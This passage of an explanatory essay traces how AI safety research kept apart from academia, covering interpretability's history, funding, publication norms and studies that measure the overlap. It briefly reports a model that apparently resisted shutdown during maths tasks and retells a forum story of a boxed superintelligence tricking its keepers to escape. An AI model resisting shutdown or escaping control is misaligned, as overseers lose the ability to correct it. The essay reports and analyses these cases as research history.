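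Barez and colleagues also give much of the history that the early guides left out. They link today's search for circuits to research from 1992 that extracted simple machines from neural networks. They trace sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool of the mid-2020s, to work on sparse coding from 1996. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by rewriting a network's activity as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. The field borrowed this approach from sparse coding, as Elhage and colleagues had already described undoing superposition as a fairly standard problem in that area. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability, which Casper had urged, as one of the field's six main approaches.

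The two communities' venues have merged less. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel about the divide, but a year later Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops. An ACL rule on early online publication had discouraged them from submitting to ACL venues until ACL changed it. By 2025 BlackboxNLP was running a shared competition on a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, according to the references in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). That August, Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire planned a meeting of academic and industry researchers. Potts (2025) wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for it.

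Some interpretability research is still published outside academic venues. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's team presents informal results on the company's website and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team expects never to turn some of them into a paper. This gets ideas out quickly, but language researchers who search conference proceedings will not find them.

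### What the laboratories expect from it

The field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field would probably not achieve its most ambitious aim, which was to understand a model's thinking deeply and reliably before companies deployed systems as capable as people. He had once given the work a small chance of mattering enormously, but now thought it was likely to matter moderately, as one safeguard among several. He also thought the subject was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

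The experience of Neel Nanda's team supported this. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed them, and simple probes had beaten more elaborate tools. When a model seemed to resist being shut down partway through some maths problems, the team first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was treating the task as one it was supposed to finish. They told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the resistance disappeared, so they never needed to look inside the network. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had turned to safety problems on which it could measure progress in today's models.

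Anthropic has been more hopeful. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that better interpretability could greatly help people limit the errors a system might make. He added that without it, AI cannot legally be used for some decisions that require an explanation, such as mortgage assessments. He was describing what the research could achieve if it succeeded, so he and Nanda disagree less about its value than about how likely it is to succeed in time. In June 2026, Anthropic's researchers still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

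The success of simple probes partly vindicates the language researchers, who had spent years learning when to trust probes. A probe that detects deception in the laboratory may have picked up an accidental feature of the test, and these researchers had designed control tasks to expose that kind of error.

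## Why the separation lasted, and how large it is

Interpretability researchers from the two communities quarreled publicly in 2023, but within about two years they were writing papers together. The wider separation between safety researchers and universities was about two decades old by then. It began largely because academics were hostile, but many safety researchers kept avoiding academic publication after that hostility had started to fade.

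### What researchers told Krueger

In 2022 David Krueger, the AI professor who remembered alignment as a fringe subject, urged several safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. He condensed their conversations into one dialogue in *Publish or perish* (2023).

The researchers first told Krueger that papers were a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He answered that people they had never met might have valuable expertise. The researchers agreed but said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone to help, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. He concluded that funders should make grants depend on results that outsiders could read.

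Krueger later suggested, more cynically, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a researcher's work. Anyone who wants to work on the same subject has to talk to her, and more skilled researchers can't easily show that she is wrong or out of date. Readers objected that anyone can open a forum post, and that people who post an idea without publishing it risk losing the credit. One reader thought boredom was a more likely explanation, since people who find academic writing tedious will tend to exaggerate its drawbacks. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of planning a moat, but that whatever their motives, they were avoiding competition that would have pushed them to write more clearly.

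Krueger's dialogue can't show how common each excuse was, because it is a stylised version of a few conversations and, as a professor, he had his own reasons to value papers. But nobody in it mentions hostile referees or rejected papers. By 2022 these researchers were staying away mainly because they thought they had too little to gain.

### How the separation sustained itself

Forum publication changed who checked the work. A journal editor who receives a paper on machine learning looks for a referee who knows that part of the subject, even one who has never heard of AI risk. On a forum, only people who already read it comment. In a comment under Krueger's post, one occasional visitor complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work". His example was a LessWrong discussion that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as if nobody had thought of it before. He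 didn't name the earlier work, so his example is hard to check.

The Alignment Forum is harder to join. Transformer reports that the forum's moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough for membership. Applicants have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A professor who has published on a related subject for years may have to build that trust from the beginning.

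Private money let AI safety researchers work apart from adjacent academic fields for a long time. University researchers need papers to get jobs and grants, but a donor who follows the forums can judge a researcher without reading any papers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Some of this money went to universities, and the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants went largely to professors. Private funding therefore keeps researchers apart only when donors don't ask for work that outsiders can use.

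Recruitment through friends and shared reading had a similar effect. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied it in an ethnography, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that they began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund. They wanted to see how the money would affect a small, close-knit community, and started with the people and projects the fund supported. According to CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where they worked, they then analysed the community's forums and careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In a related study, they asked people who worked on alignment what they did and how they knew they were making progress.

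Ahmed described the results on another podcast, Overthink (*Episode 101*). Many members of the community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy or physics. She did not list psychology, which fits the shortage of people who could run experiments on human judges. Newcomers read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, and its members built on each other's forum posts quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

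Hiring from such a network saves a small employer time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a stranger, whom he had to vet. After several hundred decisions like this, most people in the field know each other, but few know anyone in a neighbouring department.

Ahmed also found that the separation was incomplete. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Her evidence is weakened because the team did not compare safety research with other young fields, and because academics also hire people they know. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose contributors helped to review one another's papers. The editors told Hendrix that earlier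 referees elsewhere had discouraged criticism of the AI research community. That may justify friendlier reviewing, but safety researchers gave a similar reason for setting up their own forums.

Some researchers also kept results secret. MIRI withheld much of its later work for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, and a researcher with that worry can't send her paper to anonymous referees. Academic custom strongly favours disclosure, and many academics objected when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. AI companies have since added commercial reasons for secrecy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared.

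Academics had dismissed the subject for years. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The forums sometimes made this worse. In an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger retells a kind of story that was common on LessWrong, in which a superintelligent machine is allowed to answer only one yes-or-no question a day. The machine notices tiny rounding errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and devises a plan to trick everyone and escape. Krueger says many people object to the story's assumption that the machine is as intelligent as it needs to be.

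An academic who met such a story early on was unlikely to come back. The people who stayed accepted the assumption and so had little reason to defend it, which made the discussion seem even stranger to the next visitor.

Computer scientists have largely changed their minds, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Other disciplines have been slower. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, the economist Jakub Growiec complains about his experience with a paper on existential risk and economic growth.

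### The case for working apart

Many safety researchers think they were right to stay out of academia, and their simplest argument is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. By then a company may have replaced the model a paper studied. A commenter on Krueger's post who had left neuroscience for LessWrong considered the forum far better than a journal. He wrote that forum readers can start discussing a paper at once and in public, whereas referees discuss it in private. He said neuroscientists had considered a similar system in about 2003 but were too attached to journals to adopt it.

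Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. The work is unpaid and difficult. So many overworked reviewers have handed it to ChatGPT that one leading conference added a statement condemning the practice.

Publishing can also change what people work on. Academics complain that colleagues chase fashionable subjects, exaggerate their results and divide one finding among several papers. Another commenter on Krueger's post estimated that getting published at a machine learning conference would cut some people's useful work by half or more, especially if it influenced their choice of project. He compared safety researchers to climate modellers, who he said should spend most of their time improving their models with one another, in their own jargon. He had found other ways to reach neuroscientists, the academics he most needed. He sometimes read their papers closely and talked to the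 authors, and one told him he might be the first person to do so apart from close collaborators and referees.

The most important argument is that people who aren't trying to solve the problem will drift away from it. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how to stop a very capable machine from deceiving its makers. No such machine exists, so she studies whether a small model gives false answers in a quiz, and other groups publish papers reporting higher scores. When higher scores no longer help her understand deception, she will abandon the quiz if she cares about the problem, but she has a strong reason to continue if she needs three papers to graduate. The essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* urges safety researchers to join universities. In the debate under it, one reader argued that academics would tend to work on today's systems and on parts of the problem they could finish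 quickly. Another feared that a university would accept money for a professorship in AI safety and mention the subject in its press releases, but let its staff carry on as before.

A dozen people might make a difference if they were free to spend five years on an unfashionable question, but they would make little difference by joining the thousands of academics who already publish papers.

### The case for scrutiny

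A group that doesn't have to publish, and that chooses its own problem and judges its own progress, can still spend years on a question that doesn't matter, and its members may be the last to notice. One of Krueger's supporters, who wrote for both journals and forums, said it was easy to mistake work for real progress when a referee would quickly have shown that it repeated earlier research or had not been thought through. The reviewers Open Philanthropy hired in 2016 found such faults in MIRI's paper on delayed results.

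The same commenter thought that researchers were misjudging whether papers were worth writing. The person who writes a paper puts in nearly all of the effort, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who can build on it. A researcher who counts only her own benefit will publish too little, even if she judges that effort honestly. The commenter considered informal online papers a reasonable compromise because they reach outsiders without the delay of review, though they attract less criticism.

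Papers also let ordinary researchers contribute. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that universities and companies together make progress even though many of their researchers are mediocre, while the forums owed their successes to a few exceptional people. It said that expanding the forums would mostly add bad work. It also proposed that safety researchers break their problem into precise pieces that senior academics could take up. A reader replied that in a field this young, finding the right pieces might be the hardest part.

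Trust also matters, because politicians can't check technical claims themselves. *Against EA community received wisdom* points out that governments rely on peer review where they can. A regulator has no comparable reason to trust votes on a forum, though that does not prove peer review is accurate. Insiders can also mislead themselves. In 2025 a group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming" AI could repeat the mistakes of scientists who taught apes to use language in the 1970s. A small circle of people who already expected rogue behaviour were writing most of the papers, and they might see it where it wasn't.

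The arguments for separation apply to different kinds of research. Speed matters a great deal when testing the latest model, but hardly at all when proving a theorem about machines that trust their own proofs, because the theorem will still be true after a year of peer review. MIRI's early work was mostly of the second kind. The argument about drift suits MIRI better, because its questions were remote from anything academics could measure. But that argument concerns how to choose a problem and gives no reason to keep the finished proof from specialists. By the end of the discussion under Krueger's post, one of his sharpest critics agreed that more of LessWrong's researchers should make their work publishable. He wrote that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world later, and that there was no longer time to wait.

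### Norms proposed in 2026

Navaie (2026), an engineer at Lancaster University, has since proposed rules meant to keep the benefits of scrutiny without requiring full disclosure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that ordinary AI research is a poor model for safety research, because it rewards good average performance while safety researchers have to rule out rare disasters. The paper's eight principles include independent verification of important claims and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Four levels of disclosure allow researchers to hold back dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and a separate procedure settles disputes about what is too dangerous to publish.

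Navaie tried out part of his method on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers that cite any of these could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not compare them with ordinary AI papers, which may do no better. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

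### How much academics contributed

Nobody has measured the whole separation, but several people have measured parts of it. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried in 2020 to estimate how much academics had added to AI safety while working on something else. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* starts from between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimates what share of their work is relevant:

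*relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)*

C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also makes today's systems safer. S is the share directly about the safety of today's systems. SL is the part of all this present-day safety work that would also help with far more capable machines.

If, to use invented figures, C is 80 percent, CS 5 percent, S 1 percent and SL 10 percent, the relevant share is 0.5 percent, or 450 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that work done for other reasons was worth 80 percent less than work aimed at the problem, so these 450 would count as 90. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, only 37 of them full-time. He concluded that the academics' contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's.

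The estimate depends heavily on SL, which nobody knows. If SL were 1 percent, the 90 would fall to 9. Leech said he was confident that the contribution was notable, but not confident in his particular figures. He also left out things that favour universities, such as influence on policy and senior researchers who can train students.

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. He thought the core problems needed "really focused attention" and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70 percent of the work by value. By that guess, the 450 academics in the example above would have achieved about as much as 40 dedicated researchers. Shlegeris also noticed that Leech's nine academic examples covered two decades, and that two examples Leech gave from the dedicated community in 2019 alone seemed more significant.

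Leech and Shlegeris disagree over the same question as the two sides of the argument about drift. Leech wrote that somebody should study how often scientists solve a problem by accident. Without such a study, his 80 percent discount and Shlegeris's larger one are both guesses.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different division, between people who study the safety of advanced AI and people who study its present social harms, such as biased decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from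 the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They sorted authors by the papers they had written.

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If these authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent. The division is real, but this figure overstates it. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed. The paper also reports that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' were within their own group. These figures match the 83.1 percent exactly if the calculation excludes mixed authors, so the 83.1 percent describes only the half of the authors who had stayed on one side.

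Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the groups fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one group to the other. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of this dependence on a few people comes from the structure of the whole network, in which some authors have far more collaborators than others. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

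Every author in the study had published at an academic conference. People who wrote only for LessWrong are not in it, so the study can't measure how far the forums were from universities. Counting co-authorships also leaves out people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

### Who publishes at conferences

A count from 2026 comes closer to answering that question. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for one conference's 2026 meeting, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and identified 2,328 papers on the safety of advanced AI. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The full texts were then searched for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders.

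In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, the search found a link in 150 of 954 papers. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56 percent to 16 percent because people outside these organisations wrote about 800 papers in 2026, up from four in 2019.

The true share of linked papers is probably higher, because the search covered only the organisations on its list, and only each paper's first page and acknowledgements. The count is also based on funding and jobs, which are an imperfect guide to who belongs to which community. It can include a professor with an Open Philanthropy grant who has never opened LessWrong and miss a student who reads it every day but has no grant.

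Most of the growth was in subjects that MIRI had not worked on. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, training models to behave well for 457, and agent foundations for 27. Academics joined safety research in large numbers, but few took up the questions it began with.

### What counts as safety research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their definition includes work on bias and privacy, which safety organisations often treat as outside their field. They think the boundary matters because it influences what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult. By their definition, the division that Roytburg and Miller found is within safety research.

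Leech used a different test. He counted anything that helps people control very advanced AI, whatever its authors were trying to do. Four invented projects show how much depends on the choice:

| Project | Leech: does it help control advanced AI? | Harding and Kirk-Giannini: does it aim to reduce harm? | The 2026 conference count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotics team teaches robots by demonstration to save programming time, and the method later helps machines learn human values | Yes | No | No |
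| A team removes racial bias from hiring software | Only if the method carries over | Yes | No, it belongs under ethics |
| A theorist posts a proof about self-improving machines on a forum | Yes, if the proof is useful | Yes | No, it isn't a conference paper |
| A conference paper shows how to detect deception in language models | Yes, if the method carries over | Yes | Yes |

Broad definitions make the field look larger and more academic. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a project that tracks research worldwide, includes almost anything related to the safety or security of AI. It counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. The 2026 conference count uses a narrower definition and includes 215 papers from 2019 to 2023, just under 1 percent of those the three conferences accepted. Most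 of the gap between 45,000 and 215 is because ETO covers all journals and conferences instead of three, so the percentages are the fairer comparison.

These paper counts all exclude forum posts and start in 2018 or later. They measure the separation only after it had begun to shrink, and leave out the years when most of MIRI's work appeared on its own website and LessWrong.
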